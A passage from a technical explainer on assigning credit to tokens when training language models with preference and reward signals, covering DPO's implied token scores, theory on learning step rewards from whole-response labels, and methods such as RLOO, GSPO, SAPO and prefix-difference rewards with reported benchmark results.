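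$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{p_t}{p^{\text{ref}}_t}$$

Here $p_t$ and $p^{\text{ref}}_t$ are the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give to token $t$ after the text before it.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) worked out what each token's term means. At the optimum, it equals the token's reward plus the change in value the token causes. If the whole reward comes at the end, the terms are again changes in value, and they sum to the final score minus the value of the prompt. This value differs slightly from a plain average because it gives extra weight to the best continuations, which the optimal policy will favour. The paper also proves that this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to shaping by a potential.

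In the library example, the original policy is the reference and $\beta$ is about 0.62, so a score of 1 makes a response five times as likely relative to a response that scores 0. The optimal policy opens with A 57.5 per cent of the time instead of 50, so the implied score of that opening is 0.62 × log(0.575/0.5), or about +0.09. Matching steps then add 0.05, for a total of +0.14. Opening with B gets −0.10 and matching steps after it get +0.24, which also totals +0.14. Both mismatched responses total −0.86. The gap between good and bad responses is still exactly 1, but the individual credits differ from those calculated earlier.

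A negative DPO token score doesn't mean the token is harmful. Rafailov and colleagues show that the implied scores, averaged over what the reference policy would write, can't be positive and are negative whenever the trained policy differs from the reference policy. Even preferred responses often become less likely during training, especially if developers first fine-tuned the reference policy on them.

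### Whether the implied scores land in the right place

The theory describes a perfectly trained policy, and the evidence on real ones is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The implied scores changed at the altered words and hardly anywhere else, although the training labels covered only complete summaries. The authors call this evidence qualitative, and it rests on a handful of examples.

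They also tested whether searching for responses to which the trained policy assigns high probability would improve the summaries, as the theory predicts. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step instead of one raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. The implied scores evidently carry some useful information, but a wider search also exploits their errors.

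*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a less favourable example. On a question about rearranging numbers, a modified version of DPO gave high scores to critical words such as "descending order" and penalized the incorrect tokens in the losing answer, while ordinary DPO was much less precise. Yet the two methods picked the preferred response on held-out data almost equally often, with accuracies of 73.6 and 72.2 per cent, so two models can rank whole responses about equally well while assigning credit to tokens quite differently.

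The credit each token receives can also change during training, even though the preference labels stay the same. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked the weights that their variant of DPO learned to place on tokens. Only about a third of the tokens with the highest weights early in training were still in the top fifth at the end, compared with the fifth expected by chance. They cite earlier work in which DPO's implied scores put too much weight on punctuation and line breaks, and they suggest that this is noise from the early stages of training.

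### Many token scores for one response score

Even perfect training would not determine a unique set of token scores, because adding any potential difference to them changes the individual scores but not the gap between any two responses' total scores. Rafailov and colleagues treat token rewards that differ only in this way as equivalent, since they imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The table gives four equivalent sets of scores for the library example.

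| | All at the end | Change in value | DPO at its optimum | An arbitrary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | 0 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +5 |
| then matching steps | +1 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −4 |
| then mismatched steps | 0 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −5 |
| Recommends B | 0 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −5 |
| then matching steps | +1 | +0.40 | +0.24 | +6 |
| then mismatched steps | 0 | −0.60 | −0.76 | +5 |

In every column, a matching response scores 1 higher than a mismatched one. But the last column gives +5 to the wrong installation steps after a recommendation of B, and −4 to the right ones after a recommendation of A. Developers can't rule out token scores like these, no matter how many whole-response preferences they collect.

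Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove a closely related result, that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give any score to an unfinished one. For example, it could score every unfinished response at zero and give an informative score only once the last token is added. Such a model would fit the training data perfectly, but its scores would not help in choosing the next token.

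Extra conditions can single out one set of scores. If the credits must average zero at every prefix under a particular policy, only that policy's changes in value meet the condition. In the example, the credits for the two openings average 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0. DPO's formula also fixes the choice, and Zhao and colleagues argue that it is practical because anyone with the same two policies will get the same scores. Both conventions are sensible for training, but each makes the credit depend on a policy as well as on the text.

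Developers also have to decide how to combine token scores. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) fits token scores to preferences between whole texts, combining the scores by sum, average or a soft version of the maximum. If all the token scores are positive, a sum favours longer texts. The same preferences will therefore produce different token scores depending on the rule, and a comparison of two finished texts doesn't show which rule the labeller had in mind.

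### Learning step scores from whole-response labels

Training needs step scores whose totals stay accurate when the policy changes, not the true score of each step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that labels for whole responses can be enough to learn such scores, even if those labels don't determine the true ones.

In this set-up, a run consists of $H$ steps. Each step has a true reward that depends only on the current state and the action, but the learner sees only the total for the run. From a fixed collection of $n$ runs, the learner uses least squares to choose the step-reward function $\hat r$ whose predicted rewards, summed over each run, best fit the recorded totals. Even if these predicted totals are right on the recorded runs, they could be wrong on the runs of a new policy, which combines the steps differently.

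How badly this can go depends on how well the data cover the new policy $\pi$. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that a policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The step coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the new policy and the policy that produced the data:

$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{data}}}(s,a)}$$

A small coefficient means that the data contain every step the new policy is likely to take, though not necessarily in the same combinations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the new policy's estimated score is then at most of the order of

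$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Coverage of steps is far easier to get than coverage of complete runs. Suppose a task has 30 steps with two options each, and the state records only the step number. The data policy chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. At each step, the new policy takes that option twice as often as the data policy, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2. For the complete run, the ratio is $2^{30}$, more than a billion.

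In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated that learning from one label per run requires about $H$ times as much data as learning from a label for every step, where $H$ is the number of steps, and proved that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. For a 20-step task, that is up to about twenty times as many runs. Labelling whole runs could still cost less if step labels are expensive enough. Comparisons between runs can replace numerical totals, and the amount of data needed grows with the number of steps in the same way. But in the bound that Jia and colleagues give for comparisons, the error grows exponentially with the range of possible scores, because under the Bradley–Terry model a comparison between a very good run and a very bad one almost always comes out the same way.

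### Why errors don't simply cancel

The proof relies on what the paper calls the change of trajectory measure lemma. The concern is that the learned score might be 5 too high on one step and 5 too low on another, so that the errors cancel in the data but not under the new policy.

A small example shows why this can't happen when runs share states. Suppose the openings P and Q both lead to the same state, from which a run can continue with X or Y. Let $e$ be the learned score's error on each part. The data contain P then X, P then Y, and Q then X, and the learned totals are right for all three. For the missing combination,

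$$e(Q) + e(Y) = [e(Q)+e(X)] + [e(P)+e(Y)] - [e(P)+e(X)] = 0$$

The learned total is therefore also right for Q then Y, which never appeared in the data. The individual errors may be large, but any run through that state includes one error of each sign, so they cancel. This is the additivity test from the previous section, applied to errors.

The lemma extends the idea to noisy data and long runs. If the data policy often visits a state, the total error on the runs through it can be small only if the error up to that state is nearly constant and the error after it nearly cancels that constant. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and the coverage condition then keeps them fairly rare under the new policy. On the remaining runs, the partial sums stay under control from one step to the next. For any such error function $f$, the lemma gives

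$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \lesssim H^3\, C_{\text{step}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $f(\tau)$ is the total error on a run $\tau$.

### The limit for token-by-token writing

In a language model, the state is the whole prefix, so two different openings never lead to the same state. P and Q remain part of every later prefix, and what the learner finds out about X after P may not apply to X after Q. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss DPO. At the last token, the state and action together are the complete response, so step coverage reduces to coverage of whole responses.

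Modest changes in token probabilities can make the ratio for a whole response enormous. Suppose the data policy gives each token of a 500-token response a probability of 0.9, and the new policy gives each a probability of 1. The ratio for the response is then $(1/0.9)^{500}$, or more than $10^{22}$. A guarantee that needs data in proportion to this ratio is useless in practice.

The library example shows a trade-off between coverage and the range of scores that step rewards can express. If the state omits which library the response recommended, both openings lead to the same state and coverage is good, but no step rewards can express the score. If the state contains the full text, step rewards can express any score, but coverage is extremely poor. The ideal state would record only which library the response recommended. Hundreds of differently worded recommendations of A would then share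 a state, and the step rewards could still depend on whether the installation steps match the recommended library.

A neural network may learn something like this by treating similar prefixes alike. Ren and Xie mention weaker coverage conditions that count a difference between policies only if one of the candidate functions can detect it, and these may describe such a network better. Learning token scores from whole responses may therefore still work despite the limit, and DPO's success with the altered salary suggests that it sometimes does. The limit shows that success depends on how the network generalizes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

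The theorem also assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie consider a run that succeeds only if every step succeeds, much like a response that is harmless only if every sentence is harmless. In their worst case, the number of runs needed for even moderately good performance doubles with each extra step, despite excellent step coverage. With 20 steps, it exceeds 260,000. Nearly every recorded run fails, and a failure doesn't show which step went wrong. Safety data will often be easier to learn from, because most sentences are harmless and a bad response may contain only one bad sentence.

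A learner that collects its own data faces similar limits. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels when good coverage is possible. But it also constructs two-step problems in which outcome labels require exponentially more data as the reward function gains parameters. In environments without randomness, which include text generation, a value function can be fitted directly, without separate step rewards, by requiring its differences along each run to add up to the recorded outcome.

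### Advantages are safe as step rewards and Q-functions are not

Developers often estimate step scores by having a policy finish the response many times from each step. They can then reward either the expected final score or the change in it. The Q-function gives the expected final score after an action. For a language model, the Q-value of token $t$ is $V_t$, and its advantage is $V_t - V_{t-1}$.

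Only advantages telescope, so Q-values cannot replace them as token scores. In the library example, the Q-values for recommending A and then giving matching steps are 0.9 and 1, which total 1.9. For B they are 0.6 and 1, which total 1.6. A policy trained to maximize this total would always recommend A, although both responses deserve the same score. The advantages total +0.25 for each response.

The mistake does the user no harm here, but Jia and colleagues constructed a case where it does harm. An agent first chooses between two branches, b and c, and gets no reward for that choice. In b its next action earns 1 or 0, and in c it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is to enter b and earn 1. The Q-values and advantages come from a policy that enters b and takes the worse action in either branch.

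| Plan | True score | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| b, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| c, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| c, worse action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

With Q-values as rewards, the agent enters c and loses a third of the available score. The Q-value for entering c already includes the 1/2 the weak policy would earn there, and the next Q-value includes it again. Advantages recover the true scores exactly, because in this case the weak policy's expected score is zero.

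The paper proves that using the advantages of any fixed policy as rewards, even a poor policy, gives the same optimal policy as the original reward. If the advantages are only estimates, the possible loss grows with their error, with the number of steps and with gaps in coverage. The authors conclude that the common practice of using estimated Q-values in place of a reward is theoretically wrong. Their objection applies to process reward models whose step labels estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer, if a developer adds those scores up as rewards, because the sum counts the same expected success more than once. It doesn't apply to using a Q-value once to choose the most promising next step.

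### Having a local score and judging it locally

The argument for whole responses ended with the claim that any score for a part must derive from the score for the whole. Value differences fit that claim because they are derived from the whole-response score, so the claim doesn't rule out local scores. Even a property that only the complete response has, such as whether it leaves something out, can be represented exactly as token credits.

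In the ibuprofen example, suppose a response scores 1 if it warns people with stomach ulcers and 0 if it doesn't. If the policy adds the warning 70 per cent of the time, the value after "Take ibuprofen for the pain" is 0.7. The warning then gets a score of +0.3. If the policy ends the response without the warning, the end marker gets −0.7, so the penalty for the omission falls on a specific token.

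A labeller who saw only the end marker could not have assigned it −0.7, because that number depends on the verdict on the finished response and on how often this policy would have gone on to add the warning. The tokens of a leaked phone number also have credits, but a labeller needs to see only the digits to assign them.

Calculating the credits directly also takes a lot of computation. With 100 sampled continuations, the estimate of a value of 0.9 is typically off by about 0.03, which is accurate enough to detect a credit of 0.15 but not one of 0.01. Sampling that many continuations after every token of a 500-token response requires generating and scoring 50,000 responses. A value model avoids most of that work by generalizing from one prefix to another, but it still has to be trained on scores for finished responses.

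## Training that treats the whole response as one action

Estimating credits for tokens takes a lot of computation, so some training methods instead treat the complete response as one action with one score. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this loses nothing in preference training, because the next state is certain once the model has picked a token, and the reward model gives its score only at the end. The problem reduces to choosing one response to each prompt and receiving one score for it. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull brings one payout.

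Treating the whole response as one action changes only the training update, and the model still writes one token at a time. The argument for this approach fits single answers better than agents, because a search engine or a user can reply in ways the model's tokens don't determine.

### REINFORCE and leave-one-out

The simplest one-action method is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It changes the policy in the direction

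$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score minus the drift penalty for the whole response. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change in the model's parameters that most increases the log-probability of the response. The baseline $b$ is a typical score, so responses that beat it become more likely and the rest become less likely. Because probabilities must always add up to 1, subtracting a baseline has no effect on the average update, but a good baseline makes individual updates much less noisy.

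Ahmadian and colleagues first used the moving average of all scores during training as the baseline. That ignores the difficulty of the prompt, so a poor answer to an easy question can look like a success. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)$$

Leaving out the response's own score keeps the baseline independent of the response it is judging, which is what keeps the average update correct.

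Suppose the policy writes four responses to the bleach question, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 after the drift penalty. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that these are the only possible responses and that each starts with a probability of 0.25. Finally, suppose the model has one adjustable number per response and a softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. The last column shows the result of one RLOO update with a step size of 0.4.

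| Response | Score | Average of the others | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns and explains why | 2 | 0 | +2.00 | +1.34 | 0.30 |
| Warns without a reason | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +0.45 | 0.26 |
| Changes the subject | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.45 | 0.23 |
| Says it is fine | −1 | 1 | −2.00 | −1.34 | 0.20 |

The expected score rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. GRPO's advantages have the same order and proportions as RLOO's here. But if all four scores were ten times closer together, RLOO's advantages would shrink tenfold, while GRPO's would not change, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores.

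A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so when RLOO gives the first response an advantage of +2.00, it applies that advantage to every token. On samples from the current policy, this is the same update as treating each token as a separate action with an advantage of +2.00. The two updates differ only if tokens get different advantages, or if the samples come from an older version of the policy and the algorithm has to correct for that.

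### A test on summaries and dialogues

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the effect of giving tokens different advantages. They trained the open model Pythia-6.9B on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and Llama-7B on the dialogues only. In each of these three settings, all methods that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 then compared each method's responses to 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries or, for dialogues, with the responses that people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

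| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-action version | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The cleanest comparison is between REINFORCE and its token-action version, which the paper calls vanilla policy gradient. The token-action version gives each token the reward from that point on, minus a learned estimate of the prefix's value. REINFORCE's win rate is higher by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 prompts, chance typically moves the difference between two independent win rates by about 2 points, so these results are closer to a tie than a win. A tie still favours REINFORCE, which is simpler because it needs no value model.

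RLOO's lead over PPO is much larger, at 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points with four samples, but the two methods differ in several ways. PPO appears to have trained poorly on the Llama dialogues, where its responses averaged about 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO. GPT-4's ratings may reflect that brevity as much as any other flaw. The gap is evidence that PPO is hard to run well, but only weak evidence about whether to treat the whole response or each token as an action.

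Further experiments with PPO help to explain the tie. The more PPO was set to rely on the value model's predictions instead of the final score when computing each advantage, the lower its reward. PPO's limit on large probability changes took effect less than 5 per cent of the time, and removing it did no harm. The paper suggests that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so updates are less noisy than in games or robotics and a value model that introduces its own errors offers little benefit.

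The authors acknowledge that the study had no real rewards for partial responses, so its token-action methods had to infer all credit from the same final scores that REINFORCE used directly. The results therefore suggest that modelling unfinished responses is unnecessary when nobody has judged them, but judgments of individual sentences might still be useful. The authors also did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human preferences or study reward hacking. The responses were short, which makes sharing one advantage across all tokens less harmful.

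### Stale samples and the whole-response ratio

Large training runs rarely use only fresh samples. Writing responses is slow, so developers generate a big batch, split it into parts and update the model after each part. By the last part, the samples come from an outdated policy. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces GRPO's token ratios with one for the whole response:

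$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The exponent turns the product of the token ratios into their geometric mean. Without the exponent, small changes would compound. If every token in a 500-token response became 1 per cent more likely, the ratio would be about 145, and if every token became 1 per cent less likely, it would be about 0.007. With the exponent, the ratios are 1.01 and 0.99, so the same limits can apply to responses of any length.

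Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO misuses importance sampling. An importance ratio corrects for outdated samples only on average over many draws, but GRPO has a single draw from each next-token distribution. They say the resulting noise builds up over long responses and can make training collapse, often irreversibly. They therefore argue that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward.

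The Qwen team tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its sub-networks ("experts") for each token. A single update changed about 10 per cent of the experts activated for the same response, so the probabilities of individual tokens could change sharply even when the probability of the whole response stayed about the same. GRPO converged properly only with Routing Replay, which makes the updated model reuse the experts the old policy had chosen, whereas GSPO trained stably without it. GSPO also did better than GRPO on competition mathematics and programming for the same amount of computation, and the team later used it to train its Qwen3 models.

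GSPO achieved this while excluding about a hundred times as many tokens from its updates as GRPO. Its limits on the ratio were 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. If one token in a successful 500-token response goes from a probability of 0.1 to 0.5 and the others stay the same, GRPO excludes only that token. GSPO's ratio for the response is $5^{1/500}$, or about 1.003, which is above its upper limit, so it excludes all 500 tokens. Zheng and colleagues take GSPO's better results despite these exclusions as a sign of how noisy GRPO's token updates are.

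Later work on agents also favours the whole-response ratio. *ARLArena* (2026) compared several methods and found that limiting updates for each response as a whole was a key factor in stable training over many turns. *Glasseek* (2026) trains search agents with a method based on GSPO.

### When token ratios are good enough

The principle of matching units is less secure than these results suggest. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a later paper from the same team, showed that token-level updates can optimize a whole-response reward as long as the policy has changed only slightly. Write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. The ratio for the response, before any length normalization, is then

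$$\prod_{t}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t}\delta_t$$

when the changes are small. The right-hand side is a sum over tokens, and an update built from separate token ratios follows its gradient. For 500 tokens that each become 0.01 per cent more likely, the approximation gives 1.05 and the exact ratio is 1.051. If each becomes 1 per cent more likely, the approximation gives 6 and the exact ratio is 145.

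The changes become too large when samples are outdated, or when the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In mixture-of-experts models, both problems get worse when the active experts change.

The team tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 4,096 mathematics problems, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With fresh samples, a basic token-level method that corrected for the software mismatch was the most stable and scored highest. Training soon collapsed without the correction. Dividing by response length, as GRPO and GSPO do, kept training stable but lowered the scores. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless the method both limited token ratios and used Routing Replay.

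The paper did not include GSPO in these experiments, so it doesn't show which method is better with outdated samples. But it shows that rewarding whole responses while updating token by token is harmless under the right conditions. Much of GSPO's advantage may come from working better when those conditions fail, particularly in mixture-of-experts models.

### The cost of dividing by length

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, identify a length bias in GSPO's formula. Each response has the same total weight, so a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response. This favours short correct answers and punishes long wrong ones too lightly. GRPO has the same bias, but there the two effects roughly balance. GSPO's clipping limits tend to remove more of the wrong answers, so the effect favouring short responses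 is stronger.

In one run with an image-and-text model, GSPO's responses kept getting shorter while GRPO's grew. Multiplying each response's loss by its length fixed the problem. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3 with GSPO to 41.3, and a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 59.2 to 76.3. Responses became about one and a half times as long. *ReSPO* (2026) finds a further bias in the ratio itself, because the exponent depends on response length, so it corrects long responses less fully than short ones.

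### Back towards smaller units

Several methods since GSPO try to keep its stability without treating every token alike. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), also from the Qwen team, argue in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* that a few unusual tokens can make GSPO discard an otherwise useful response. Their method, SAPO, gives each token a weight that is highest when its ratio is 1 and falls smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1. If all the ratios in a response are close to 1 and to each other, SAPO behaves almost like a whole-response method. The team checked more than 100,000 responses and found that this condition usually held, though less reliably in a mixture-of-experts model. In their tests, SAPO stayed stable for longer than GSPO or GRPO and reached higher accuracy.

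*Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko, 2026) puts soft token limits inside a whole-response ratio. Its best version raised a 7-billion-parameter model to 91.6 per cent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 84.5 for GRPO and 82.8 for SAPO. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 6 of 30 problems, while GRPO and SAPO each solved 3. SAPO scored below GRPO overall here, but such rankings vary with the model and the settings. The paper also reports scores against GSPO on larger models, but it describes that part as "a calibrated transfer study rather than completed training on all settings", so it is weak evidence.

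Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, use a ratio that covers the response up to and including the current token. They prove that this prefix ratio gives the right update on average and has lower variance than the full product over the response. The full product includes later tokens, which add noise without helping to correct the current one. GRPO's ratio leaves out how likely the new policy is to reach the current token. GSPO's geometric mean is less noisy than the full product but isn't a correct importance weight.

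| Average score on four mathematics competitions | 4 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token ratio | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO, whole-response ratio | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| Prefix ratio, fixed limits | not tested | 55.7 |
| Prefix ratio, limits that widen with position | 51.4 | 58.8 |

The third row suggests that the ratio contributed little to the gain on the larger model. With fixed limits it only matched GSPO, and nearly all of the gain came from widening the limits for later tokens, whose prefix ratios naturally vary more. The proof assumes that a token's advantage depends only on the text so far. The experiments gave every token the advantage of the finished response, which depends on later tokens too, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the experiments.

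Another compromise is to compute one ratio per segment of a response. In *HISPO*, Lai-Dang and Shin (2026) split the response at points where the model is especially uncertain about the next token. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and sampled eight answers to each problem. HISPO beat the best competing method on all six benchmarks, by an average of 2.0 points, in the estimated chance that at least one answer was right. When they sampled new answers, its average lead over GSPO was 1.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to +4.2. That interval includes zero, and the lead in the share of all answers that were right was only 0.25 points, so the benefit of updating by segment remains unproven.

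### Why the update doesn't settle the argument

GSPO's single ratio only corrects for outdated samples. Credit comes from the advantage, which GSPO, like GRPO, shares among all tokens. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), which mixes token and whole-response ratios, instead argues that the single ratio obscures the credit due to each token. Zheng and colleagues' own variant, GSPO-token, keeps the response's ratio but lets each token have its own advantage. *SAEPO* (2026) uses this construction to combine token-level credit with whole-response limits.

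A policy can also learn a quality of individual sentences from whole-response updates. Suppose a 20-sentence response scores one point for each sentence without a spelling mistake. A misspelled sentence lowers the total, so over many samples the policy learns to avoid spelling mistakes. The signal is noisy, because if the sentences vary equally and independently, the other nineteen account for 95 per cent of the variation in the score. Scoring each sentence separately would remove that noise. In the library example, by contrast, neither sentence is good or bad alone. A token-level update with a shared advantage still works as well there as a whole-response update, because the two are identical on fresh samples.

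The best unit for an update therefore depends on how outdated the samples are, how long the responses are and whether the model switches experts, none of which affects whether an answer helps or harms anyone. The experiments with GSPO and its successors relied mostly on mathematics and code, where a checker scores only the finished answer. They compare ways of learning from that score, so their results would have been the same whether or not a person could have judged the answer sentence by sentence.

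## Deriving token scores from a whole-response reward model

A reward model gives a finished response one number, but the training algorithm doesn't have to share that number equally among the tokens. In several methods, people still judge complete responses, and only the training signal is broken down by token. How well this works depends heavily on the method. In 2026, Hu and colleagues tested their own method by having seven people vote for the best of four responses to each of 120 prompts. It won 78 prompts, ordinary GRPO won 20, and a simpler way of deriving token scores won 4.

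### The change in score from one prefix to the next

The simpler method comes from *RED* and needs nothing but an existing reward model. The layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score can do the same at every earlier token. One pass through a finished response therefore gives a score for the prompt alone, for the prompt plus the first token, and so on up to the complete response. The reward for each token is the difference between two neighbouring scores:

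$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t})$$

When these differences are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The method then subtracts the usual drift penalty from each token's reward and passes the result to PPO or another algorithm.

Suppose a model answers the bleach question with "Never do that." The response has five tokens, counting the full stop and the end marker. The table gives invented scores from two reward models.

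| Latest token | Score, model 1 | Token reward | Score, model 2 | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.2 | | 0.2 | |
| Never | 1.1 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| do | 0.9 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| that | 1.2 | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| . | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.5 |
| end marker | 1.5 | +0.3 | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| Total | | +1.3 | | +1.3 |

With model 1, most of the credit goes to "Never", which settles the answer. With model 2, "Never" gets a penalty and the full stop gets the most credit.

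### Scoring unfinished text

Model 2 gives low scores to text that breaks off in the middle of a sentence. This is reasonable when judging a finished response, since a response that really ended at "Never do" would be useless, but it is misleading as a guide to which tokens earned the score. The method's main weakness is that it relies on the reward model's scores for unfinished responses, while the model learned from finished ones. Rashid and colleagues proved that such training does not determine the scores of unfinished text, so the two models in the table could still agree about every finished response.

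Bad prefix scores do less damage than the table suggests. The rewards from token $t$ to the end of the response add up to

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \tilde r_k = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{<t})$$

An algorithm that credits each token with all the reward from that point on therefore subtracts the prefix's score from the final score. The prefix score acts as a baseline, like the value model's estimate in PPO. For the full stop in the example, this gives 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 with model 1 and 1.5 − (−0.6) = 2.1 with model 2. Model 2's prefix scores are a poor baseline, which makes updates noisier without changing them on average.

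In PPO with a perfect value model, the new rewards would make no difference because the advantages would stay the same. Any benefit must come from helping an imperfect value model. Standard RLOO adds up each response's rewards before comparing it with the other responses to the same prompt. The prompt's score then cancels, so the method would change nothing there either. *RED* reports small gains with RLOO on two of its tasks, which must come either from a version that uses each token's reward separately or from chance.

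### Mixed results for prefix scores

*RED* compares its method with PPO on three open models, using questions from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked the responses. GPT-4 also judged the results by comparing each trained model with the fine-tuned model it started from. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, leaving out ties.

| Model | PPO, wins | PPO, losses | With prefix differences, wins | With prefix differences, losses |
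|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 33.5 | 31.5 | 59.5 | 20.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 38.0 | 25.5 | 44.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 22.0 | 33.5 | 28.5 |

The gain was large for the oldest model. For the other two, wins and losses both rose, so the margin between them barely changed. On summaries of Reddit posts, the margin grew for LLaMA-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but not for LLaMA3-8B.

The paper also reports results for models trained on separate scores for helpfulness and harm. With PPO, token scores raised the share of responses that the harm model rated safe in all four comparisons, by between 0.1 and 7 percentage points. With RLOO, they raised the average helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44 to 37 per cent. All these results are based on ratings by reward models or GPT-4, not by people.

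Hu and colleagues tested prefix differences independently and got much worse results. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO and with prefix differences, starting from the same lightly fine-tuned model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with reference answers, GRPO won 37.4 per cent of comparisons and prefix differences won 13.2 per cent. Human voters also favoured GRPO. The paper does not explain why. Unreliable scores for unfinished text could explain the result, as could a poor fit between these rewards and GRPO, which has no value model for them to help.

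Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, used an ordinary whole-response reward model to reward short segments during PPO. The trained model did worse on AlpacaEval than the model it started from, and its responses were about a third as long as those from ordinary PPO. This isn't a clean test of prefix differences, because the segment rewards may have been raw scores instead of differences. Adding up raw scores would count the same success several times, as happens with Q-values.

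### Small changes to a finished response

Two methods from 2026 keep the response complete and estimate how its score would change if part of it were different.

Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), which won the human vote, multiplies GRPO's shared advantage $A$ by a different weight for each token. The reward model scores the finished response, and a backward pass computes the gradient of that score, which shows how the score would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. DATC uses this gradient to estimate how much each alternative token at a given position would raise or lower the score if the rest of the response stayed the same.

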